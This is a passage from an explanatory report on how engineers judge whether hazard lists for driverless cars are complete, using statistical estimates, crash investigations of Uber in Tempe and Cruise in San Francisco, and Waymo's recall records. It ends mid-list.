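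Other comparisons also favour STPA. In *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018), for example, analysts found more hazards with STPA plus a security extension than with a relative of FMEA. Sulaman and colleagues point out that many earlier comparisons came from people who had helped to develop STPA. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied the four methods to automatic emergency braking, but they evaluated how well each suits the technology and discussed combining them.

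The length of a hazard list does not by itself show how complete the list is. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports 176 hazards from an STPA analysis of a fully automated vehicle at the supplier Continental. Without a second list to compare it with, nobody can tell whether 176 is nearly all of the hazards or half of them.

Accident records are a harder test of a hazard list than another analyst's list. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes industrial case studies by Suokas in which HAZOP found 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

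### Capture-recapture

Safety engineers can estimate how much a list of hazards leaves out with a method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. The biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and then catch another batch. If half of the new batch have tags, the biologists had probably tagged about half of the population. For hazards, two teams' lists serve as the two catches, and the hazards that appear on both lists correspond to the tagged animals in the second catch.

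Suppose team A finds 40 hazards and team B, working separately, finds 30, of which 24 are also on team A's list. Team B has found 24 of team A's 40 hazards, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all hazards, then its 30 are 60% of the total, so the total is 50. In general, if the teams find $n_A$ and $n_B$ hazards with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50.$$

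Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 hazards, so the estimate is that 4 are missing.

Caseley and colleagues tried this on a real project. The UK Ministry of Defence had hired two competing contractors to design the same equipment for a mobile land platform, and each kept its own log of hazards. An independent safety auditor matched the two logs halfway through the assessment phase. A different auditor, who had not seen the earlier results, matched them again at the end.

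| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | In common | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, with optional features | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| Midpoint, without them | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

The ministry later dropped the optional features, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The estimated number of missing hazards fell from about 12 to 1, and Caseley and colleagues suggest that the search had matured. But the number of different hazards found also fell, from 56 to 46, which more analysis would not usually cause. The contractors may have merged or reworded entries, or the second auditor may have accepted looser matches between them.

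Matching items between two lists takes judgement, and the choice affects the estimate. One contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals where the other listed only "human error". Similarly, in the forward collision system, two of the STPA hazards each match a pair of FMEA hazards. If the hazards in each pair are counted separately, 13 hazards are in common and the estimated total is 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36, which leaves 6 missing. If each pair counts as one hazard, FMEA has 19 hazards, 11 are in common, and the estimate is 22 × 19 / 11 = 38, which leaves 8 missing.

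### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will probably find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. Suppose a system has 80 hazards, 40 easy to find and 40 hard. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any given easy hazard and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. The table gives the average result.

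| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Found by each team | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Found by both | 32.4 | 0.4 | 32.8 |

The estimate is 40 × 40 / 32.8, or about 49. The teams have found about 47 hazards between them, so they would conclude that only 2 are missing, when the real number is 33.

The size of the error depends on how closely the two teams' chances of success go together. If $p$ and $q$ are the chances that team A and team B find a given hazard, then for a real total of $N$,

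$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)}{\bar{p}\,\bar{q}}}$$

where $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ are the averages over all hazards. The covariance is positive when hazards that are hard for one team are also hard for the other, and the estimate is then too low. Hazards that neither team could ever find are the extreme case. If nobody on either team has thought about water on the road, the hazards it creates are absent from all three numbers in the formula, and there could be any number of them.

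Caseley and colleagues are confident in their comparison because the contractors had the same user requirements, worked to the same safety standard and employed similar staff. These similarities make the logs easier to compare, but they also make it more likely that both contractors overlooked the same things.

The estimate can instead be too high when two searches look for different things, because their findings then overlap less. In an example from outside safety engineering, *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two computer searches for citations in a mathematical text. One looked for labels and the other for names, and writers rarely need to use both. FMEA and STPA also look for partly different things, since FMEA focuses on components and STPA on how they interact. But the two analysts of the forward collision system worked from the same description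 of it, so their estimate of 36 could be too high or too low.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that the models tend to produce extreme underestimates or overestimates.

The specific differences between two lists are often more useful than the estimated total. For example, only one of the ministry's two contractors had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation. At the end of the phase, the ministry told the winning contractor about some possible omissions from its list. A developer of driverless cars could get more from this exercise by choosing a second team with different experience, such as firefighters or drainage engineers.

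### Saturation curves and coupon collecting

A developer can also look at how quickly new kinds of scenario appear as it records more of them. A saturation curve plots the number of kinds found so far against the number of scenarios recorded. It rises steeply at first, then flattens as repeats become common. The slope of this curve is the rate of new discoveries, which Waymo considers in its high-severity assessment.

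A developer can use the coupon collector's problem to judge when it has recorded enough scenarios. The problem is to work out how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards when each packet contains one card at random. For 50 equally common cards, the average is about 225 packets. When some cards are rarer than others, the number depends mostly on the rarest. To have a 95% chance of seeing a kind of scenario that makes up a fraction $p$ of all scenarios, a developer needs about $3/p$ recordings, or 30,000 for a kind that occurs once in 10,000.

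Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied this idea to drone recordings of German motorways. Each scenario lasted three seconds and gave the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. A neural network sorted 9,841 scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The researchers then added an imaginary category, chose its frequency, and simulated drawing scenarios at random until every category had appeared. The table shows how many draws were enough in 95% of the simulations.

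| Frequency of the imaginary category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The bottom row is close to 300,000, which matches $3/p$, because the imaginary category is the hardest to find. In the top row, finer sorting creates real categories rarer than 1 in 1,000, and these determine how many scenarios the developer needs.

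The 9,841 scenarios are therefore more than enough to call the 64-category list complete at the 1-in-1,000 level, but only a third of the number needed for the 128-category list. The two lists differ only in how finely the network sorted the traffic. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

Their figures are approximate, because they ran 100,000 simulations instead of the trillions their formula required. They also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane each made up about a third. The category frequencies therefore do not match those of real motorway traffic.

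The network received only positions and speeds, which is a larger problem for dimension completeness. Cars slowing for a flooded road may move just like cars slowing for a queue. The network would then put both in the same category, and the saturation curve would stay flat.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) draws more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from the same collection of recordings. It shows that coverage can reach 100% under certain conditions, but leaves measuring completeness to future research.

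### The chance that the next event is new

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If $f_1$ types have appeared once among $n$ events, the chance that the next event belongs to a new type is about

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events and 50 types have appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next event will be of a new type is 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%. An event picked at random from the 10,000, and treated as if it arrived after the other 9,999, would look new only if it were the sole example of its type. That is true of 50 of the 10,000 events.

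For a fleet that records 10,000 such events a month, the expected number of events next month of types not yet on file is about 50. The estimate doesn't show how many types are missing or how dangerous they are. A 0.5% chance could come from one missing type that makes up 0.5% of events, or from 5,000 missing types that each make up one in a million.

The Good-Turing estimate depends on how the engineers define a type. If they sort all 10,000 events into ten broad types, each will probably have many examples, and the estimate will be zero. If they describe every event in full detail, no two will be alike, and the estimate will be 100%. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) says that developers need either an arguably complete classification of scenarios or good reasons for what they exclude. The estimate can't supply either, because it is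 calculated from a classification the engineers have already chosen. If an engineer files a car stalled in deep water under "heavy rain", the event counts as another example of a common type and makes the list look slightly more complete.

### What a record without events can show

When a fleet has never had a particular kind of event, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is $\lambda$ per mile and events occur independently, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This chance falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3, so with 95% confidence

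$$\lambda < \frac{3}{n}.$$

For a fleet that has driven 270 million miles without a given kind of event, the limit is 3 / 270 million, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles. A developer would need about 222 million miles without a death to show in the same way that a fleet's death rate is below the US figure of one per 74 million miles.

*A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) reports that Kalra and Paddock concluded developers could not feasibly show reliability by accumulating miles on the road. A large commercial fleet can now drive the required miles, but only by carrying members of the public before the evidence is complete.

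The rule also assumes that someone would have recognized the event if it had happened. A developer that never looked for delays to ambulances can't conclude from a lack of records that its cars caused none.

The rule of three takes no account of what the developer knew before the cars started driving. Bayesian inference can include such knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one belief, such as 90% confidence from engineering evidence that the rate is below some very low value. It then uses the least favourable set of probabilities that agrees with this belief.

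Let $\theta$ be the assessor's initial confidence that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the higher rate that the developer has to rule out. After $n$ miles without an event, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

To have 95% confidence that the event rate is at most 1 per 100 million miles, a developer using the rule of three needs 300 million miles without an event. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 per 100 million miles needs only 83 million. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence in that lower rate needs 327 million.

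The final figure therefore depends heavily on the initial belief, and the method includes no check on whether that belief is justified. If the assessor's 90% comes from a hazard analysis that left out standing water, the mistake will carry through to the final figure. "Conservative" describes how the method fills in probabilities the assessor didn't state.

### Many rare hazards

Koopman's heavy-tail argument is that hazards too rare to matter individually can make up most of the risk if there are enough of them. In a hypothetical example, two fleets have the same total rate of dangerous events, but one faces 10 kinds of hazard and the other faces 1,000. After 270 million miles, each developer perfectly fixes every kind it has seen.

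| | 10 kinds | 1,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each kind | 1 per 10 million miles | 1 per billion miles |
| Total rate | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |
| Events in 270 million miles | 270 | 270 |
| Kinds seen at least once | 10 | 237 |
| Share of events that remains after the fixes | Almost none | 76% |

The developer facing 1,000 kinds has made 237 fixes instead of 10 but has removed only a quarter of the risk. Together, the 763 kinds it has not seen still cause about 76 events per 100 million miles.

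The rule of three works for a kind of event that someone specified in advance. It can't be used to conclude that the combined rate of the 763 unseen kinds is below 1.1, because they form a group only by not having happened yet. The Good-Turing estimate, which handles this case correctly, gives a 76% chance that the next event is of a new kind, since about 206 of the 270 events would be the only example of their kind.

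Koopman and Widen observe that the car industry tends to assess each hazard separately and to consider a system safe if no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk. A thousand hazards that each occur once in a billion miles might well all pass this way. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require engineers to add the risks up, while UL 4600 highly recommends it. But a developer can add up only the risks it has listed, so even a careful total will leave out the unknown part of the tail.

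How heavy the tail is on real roads is uncertain and probably varies by place. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* argues that engineers can identify the typical conditions on motorways with high confidence, although they might overlook a cyclist who shouldn't be there. In cities, the chance of meeting something unknown is considerably higher. In Waymo's check of its collision avoidance scenarios, vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways accounted for almost half of the missing events. Adding that one type of event could therefore close much of the gap, but the rest may have been more varied.

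Rare events also happen more often as a fleet grows. A company that provides 500,000 rides a week should expect an event that happens once in ten million rides about every 20 weeks. A pilot service with 5,000 rides a week would wait about 38 years on average. A growing company may therefore see new kinds of incidents more often even if its cars are no worse than before. For the same reason, a clean record from a small pilot is little evidence about what a large service will encounter.

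### Miles, rides and city-years

All of these calculations assume that future driving will resemble past driving. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that a system's operating conditions can change over time and produce situations its designers never considered. The system changes too. If 270 million miles were spread evenly over 50 software versions, each version would have driven 5.4 million. Counting only the latest version's miles would raise the upper limit from 1.1 to 56 events per 100 million miles. That is probably too strict, since most versions share most of their code, but counting every old mile in full is too generous.

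The rule of three also assumes that events are independent. This is reasonable for a pedestrian stepping in front of one car, which has little effect on another car across town. It is a poor assumption when one cause affects many cars at once. Koopman and Widen mention a mass stranding attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network, although the cars were not on the street where the concert took place.

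For such events, miles are the wrong unit of exposure. A better unit counts how many separate opportunities the danger has had to occur.

| Danger | Plausible unit of exposure |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | Mile, by type of street |
| Passenger opens a door in front of a cyclist | Ride |
| Software update contains a serious fault | Release |
| Underpass floods | Storm in a given city |
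| Earthquake damages roads and cuts power | City-year |

Suppose the fleet with 270 million miles has served ten cities for an average of three years each, or 30 city-years in total, and no earthquake has disrupted it. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 / 30, or one disruptive earthquake every ten city-years. Putting twice as many cars in each city would double the mileage without changing this limit. Even if a damaging earthquake struck each city once in 50 years on average, the fleet would have a 55% chance of not having experienced one yet.

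The limit's reliability also depends on the choice of cities. A developer can learn almost nothing about earthquake risk in San Francisco from ten years of driving in a city far from any fault line. Even during an earthquake, a thousand cars running the same software are closer to one test than to a thousand, because a flaw in how they respond would affect all of them.

A developer can assess earthquake risk without waiting for city-years to accumulate. Seismologists can estimate how often earthquakes strike each city, and engineers can test how the cars behave when traffic lights, roads and phone networks fail together. But the developer will ask for this work only if earthquakes are already on its list of risks.

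## Crash investigations: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

A crash can reveal a danger that nobody was looking for. Investigators can also request company records that outsiders rarely see, such as software logs, test procedures and internal messages. These records sometimes show whether a developer missed a risk dimension, left a combination of dimensions unhandled, or knew about a problem and failed to fix it.

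### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own automated driving system (ADS) in a Volvo, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

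| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
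| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her previous positions, so it could not calculate which way she was moving. It either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a car or bicycle normally would. As she walked into the Volvo's path, the software therefore placed her outside it for about four seconds.

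The design also did not account for jaywalking. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. It could still infer a crossing from someone's movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could not avoid her without braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause in such emergencies to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit her at about 39 mph.

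A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the pause mattered less than the limits on braking. The car was about 73 feet away when the pause began. If it had braked at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full force. With the looser limit Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been 20 to 25 mph.

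Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

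The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety management. The self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also done too little about automation complacency. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) defines this as trusting a vehicle's good performance so much that one stops monitoring it effectively.

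### Sorting the Tempe crash

Uber as a company knew about jaywalking, though it looks like a missing dimension if one examines only the prediction software. Uber's training course used motorized dummies to teach operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Since Uber could already describe the situation in its own exercises, jaywalking fits better as an unhandled value that the company left to the operator.

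Distracted operators were a known problem too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Supervisors still rarely checked video from the in-car cameras, so this part of the crash resembles a failed attempt to fix a known problem.

How often the software changes an object's classification is a less obvious dimension, but it is the best candidate for a missing one. A tester could vary a pedestrian's speed and starting point without learning that each reclassification erased her tracking history. Uber's engineers had designed the software that way, but the NTSB's account doesn't establish whether they had considered the effect on someone whom the software kept reclassifying. That can't be determined without Uber's hazard list.

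After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history, predict jaywalking, and brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also removed the pause before emergency braking, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and put two operators in each car again. In a simulation of the same crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

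The wider effect was smaller. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which NHTSA would then evaluate, but the guidance NHTSA sought comments on in 2026 is still voluntary.

### The articulated bus

The robotaxi in Koopman and Widen's example was a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco in March 2023. It had detected both halves of the bus but ignored the rear half.

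Ignoring one of two detections would probably do no harm with a rigid bus, because the front and back move together at a fixed distance. On a bus with a joint in the middle, the rear section can point in a different direction from the front, so a prediction based on the front alone can put the back of the bus in the wrong place. If the rear half is eight metres long and directly ahead, a car that measures its gap to the front half has eight metres less room than its software calculates.

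Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, so Cruise had probably recorded many of them. A more plausible gap is that its tests didn't cover different angles at the joint. Engineers could have tested an articulated bus on a straight road, marked that object type as covered, and never varied the angle. However, the public account is too brief to confirm this, so the classification remains uncertain.

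Koopman and Widen also argue that such gaps are hard for a machine-learning system to detect, because it has trouble recognizing that a relevant feature was missing from its training. For example, if the training data contain too few people in yellow clothes, the system might not recognize a construction worker in yellow as a person.

Cruise corrected the software through a recall. A developer that learns the general lesson would also test how its software handles trucks with trailers, trams and any other articulated vehicles.

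### Cruise's crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

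Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's response. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from their reports. Times are relative to the robotaxi's first contact with the woman.

- **7.9 to 5.3 seconds before:** While she crossed its lane, the robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be gone in time.
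- **4.8 seconds before:** The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that the two might collide.
- **2.9 seconds before:** The Nissan hit her in view of the robotaxi's camera. About a second later, the software stopped tracking her reliably.
- **0.78 seconds before:** She entered the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the software did not send a braking command for another half a second.
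- **Contact:** The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.
- **1.83 seconds after:** A twentieth of a second after stopping, the robotaxi set off again. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent traced the dragging to three errors, according to Carrier Management (2024). The software had lost the woman's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged the car's position. The car's body largely hid her from its lidar, and the software recorded a side impact. Cruise staff later prepared to tell NHTSA that the car was designed to pull over after a "minor collision".

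A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. The car stopped only because her legs made a wheel slip, which triggered the car's response to degraded control. Otherwise, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the crash falls within the scope of ISO 21448, the standard that covers harm occurring without a malfunction.

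In the San Francisco crash, the collision between two other road users is the strongest candidate for a missing dimension, because Cruise's software tracked both of them but did not account for the possibility that they could hit each other. The software's misclassification of the later collision as a side impact looks more like an unhandled combination, because it already distinguished between kinds of collision but failed with a person low down and very close to the car.

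The pull-over is harder to classify. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to clear traffic lanes quickly. If so, Cruise's fix worked for blocked lanes but created a new danger elsewhere, which is neither a dimension missing from the original list nor a failed fix in the usual sense. Both commissioned reports excluded Cruise's safety engineering from their scope, so they do not show which of these hazards the company had listed before the crash.

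### What Cruise told regulators

Remote staff saw and heard the collision within seconds, and a contractor photographed a trail of blood at the scene, but Cruise initially logged the crash as minor. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer first told colleagues in the company's incident channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

According to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials that day. The team that met NHTSA planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions. A poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging, although it was described as the "biggest issue" in notes from the team's preparatory meeting.

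Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but its first two written reports omitted the dragging, even though NHTSA requires a description of what happened after a crash. The company was still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior communications staff knew this was false.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to change how they respond after a crash. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

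Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. The software engineer and blogger Luu argues that Cruise's conduct was normal for a technology company, and probably more open than most. If so, there is reason to expect the same problem at other companies.

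Cruise's leaders also considered grounding the fleet until engineers had a fix, but decided against it because of the fleet's overall record. The chief executive called the crash an "edge case". By Cruise's count, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. For one event in five million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000. Miles without a collision also provide no evidence of how a car behaves after a collision.

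### Candidates for new dimensions

The crashes suggest five additions to a developer's list, and someone had recognized most of them beforehand.

| Candidate | Crash | Earlier recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful but ordinary behaviour by others | Tempe, October 2023 | Uber trained operators to expect jaywalkers |
| Changing vehicle shape | Articulated bus | Unclear |
| Behaviour after a collision | October 2023 | NHTSA listed it in guidance in 2017 |
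| Harm from a manoeuvre meant to be safe | October 2023 | San Francisco's emergency responders complained about stopped robotaxis |
| Candour with regulators | October 2023 | NHTSA already required post-crash details |

Crash records are an unreliable guide to unlawful behaviour. Ten years of records for the road in Tempe listed no pedestrian injuries or deaths. But the central strip had brick paving that looked like a footpath, and signs prohibiting people from crossing there, which suggests that the city expected some to try. A developer that tests only lawful behaviour will miss the unlawful things people regularly do.

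To cover a vehicle's behaviour after a collision, tests need to run past first contact. A simulation of the October crash that stopped there would record an 18.6 mph collision triggered by another driver and miss the dragging. The Tempe investigation had described a similar danger four years earlier. The impact pushed the woman under the Volvo, which carried her along the road.

The pull-over also shows a problem with the term "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that it means only a stable stopped state, in which the risk need not be minimal. A safety case therefore has to compare the danger of stopping where the car is with the danger of moving somewhere better.

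Candour is a dimension for evaluating the company rather than the car. It affects whether the list of risk dimensions is complete, because field monitoring depends on accurate descriptions of what happened. Anyone who later searched Cruise's records for serious injuries could have overlooked a crash still labelled "minor collision".

### Redefining safety for an open world

Koopman and Widen cite the bus crash and the dragging among their reasons for redefining safety. They argue that a driverless car has to handle four things that a human driver used to handle and that the standards mostly take for granted: dealing with unfamiliar situations, staying within the vehicle's limits, fitting in with other road users, and obeying legal and ethical rules.

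They propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints, which are limits that affected people and institutions place on risk or on other aspects of the system. Low overall risk would be one constraint among several, alongside others like the criteria in their earlier paper. They also change several related definitions:

- A loss includes harm to society, such as a blocked fire engine, and counts as a loss no matter who was to blame.
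- Risk includes patterns of losses, so a developer must notice if harm keeps falling on the same group.
- A safety case no longer covers only "a given environment", so a developer can't exclude a danger just by leaving it out of the ODD.
- Safety engineering continues for as long as the system is in use and includes learning from the field.

This approach would have helped with the October crash. Cruise concentrated on showing that the Nissan's driver was at fault, which was largely true of the first impact but irrelevant to the dragging. Engineers could have written a constraint such as "after hitting something, do not move until you know where every nearby person is" without anticipating the Nissan's role, and it would have applied whoever caused the collision.

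But the proposal doesn't solve the completeness problem. A safety case would have to show that the system meets a "comprehensive" set of constraints, and a developer can overlook a constraint as easily as a hazard. Removing the environment from the definition also makes that claim much harder to support, since no test programme can cover every condition on Earth. Koopman and Widen suggest that UL 4600 adopt the new terms, and they call their definitions the start of a discussion.

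### Hindsight

After a crash, an investigator can nearly always name a category that would have covered it. Long checklists make this easier. D'Agostino and colleagues note that UL 4600 lists hundreds of possible faults and hazards to consider. If a developer has 500 prompts and time to study only 100 in depth, any of the other 400 will look like an obvious omission after a crash that involves it.

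Evidence dated before the crash is a partial safeguard. By this standard, the criticism of Uber is strong, because its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers and its trainers had built exercises around them. The criticism of Cruise is weaker if it rests only on NHTSA's 2017 guidance, which listed "postcrash ADS behavior" as one of 12 broad headings. Engineers could have used that heading as a prompt to consider the subject, but it did not specify checking for a person under the car.

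The answer also depends on how narrowly one describes the crash. Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about predicting the October crash, which was fair for the exact sequence, in which one car throws a pedestrian into the path of another. But Cruise needed to foresee only that its car might one day hit somebody and lose track of them. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

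Hindsight can also make a fix too specific to one crash. Uber's simulation showed that its new software would have prevented the Tempe crash, but engineers had designed the changes with that crash in mind. To learn whether they had fixed the general problem, they would have needed to test the software in situations they hadn't used in the redesign, such as a person pushing a shopping trolley or a wheelchair.

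One crash can prove that a list of risk dimensions was inadequate, if investigators have the list and can show that its parameters could not have described what happened. It doesn't show how many other gaps remain, since three crashes with three different gaps could come from lists that lacked only those three dimensions or hundreds more. The Good-Turing method can't estimate the number either, because it assumes a random sample and investigators chose these crashes for their severity. They would rarely conduct this kind of investigation for a gap that has so far caused only near misses or short delays.

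## Recalls and repeated incidents in Waymo's driverless fleet

Few crashes are investigated as thoroughly as those in Tempe and San Francisco. Recalls are more common, and each one leaves a public federal record even if the defect injured nobody. Waymo's June 2026 recall was its sixth, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Two more followed in November. Some of the eight recalls concern mistakes that Waymo had already tried to correct, so they help distinguish a failed fix from a risk missing from the list.

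### What a software recall records

A US recall usually begins when a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect and files a report with NHTSA, called a Part 573 report after the federal rule that requires it. Cars don't have to be brought in for a software recall. Waymo sends the new software to its cars, and because it owns the whole fleet, it has no outside owners to notify.

The report gives the number of vehicles affected, describes the defect, the danger and the remedy, and lists the events that led to the recall. If the remedy isn't ready, the manufacturer must describe it later in an amended report, as NHTSA reminded Waymo after its flood recall. NHTSA also requires eight quarterly progress reports. If incidents continue after a fix, the agency can open a "recall query" to check whether the fix was adequate.

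Waymo writes these reports, so the chronologies are the company's own account. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave no cause there in its reports on towed vehicles, poles, gates, school buses and construction zones. The description of the defect often includes part of the cause. The reports don't include Waymo's list of hazards or its test records, so any outside classification of the failures is tentative.

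The table leaves out the May 2026 recall over flooded roads. The last column gives the most likely type of failure: a missing dimension, an unhandled value or combination, or a failed fix.

| Report filed | What happened | Vehicles | Remedy | Most likely type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | 444 | New software | Possibly a missing dimension |
| June 2024 | A car hit a utility pole while pulling over | 672 | New software and maps | Unhandled combination |
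| May 2025 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times | 1,212 | New software | Known problem, slow fix |
| December 2025 | Cars drove on after slowing or stopping for school buses | 3,067 | New software | Unhandled combination, then perhaps a failed fix |
| June 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times | 3,871 | New software and operating procedures | Unhandled combination, then a failed fix |
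| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times | 4,488 | In development, with freeway driving suspended | Failed fix |
| November 2026 | A car collided after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | 4,488 | New software | Unhandled combination |

The number of vehicles recalled is a poor measure of how serious a defect is, because most of Waymo's driverless cars share the same software and a recall usually covers nearly all of them. The tenfold rise in recall size since February 2024 is mainly due to the growth of the fleet.

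### Sorting the recalls

Two collisions with a towed pickup in Phoenix in December 2023 are the best candidate for a missing risk dimension. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup several minutes later. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo's software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that doesn't follow directly behind the vehicle towing it.

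Waymo's tests may have had no parameter for the angle between two connected vehicles. Cruise's collision with the articulated bus nine months earlier had suggested a similar gap. But Waymo may instead have tested ordinary trailers and missed only this extreme case.

The utility pole is a clearer example of an unhandled combination. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be true for a collision to occur:

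- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
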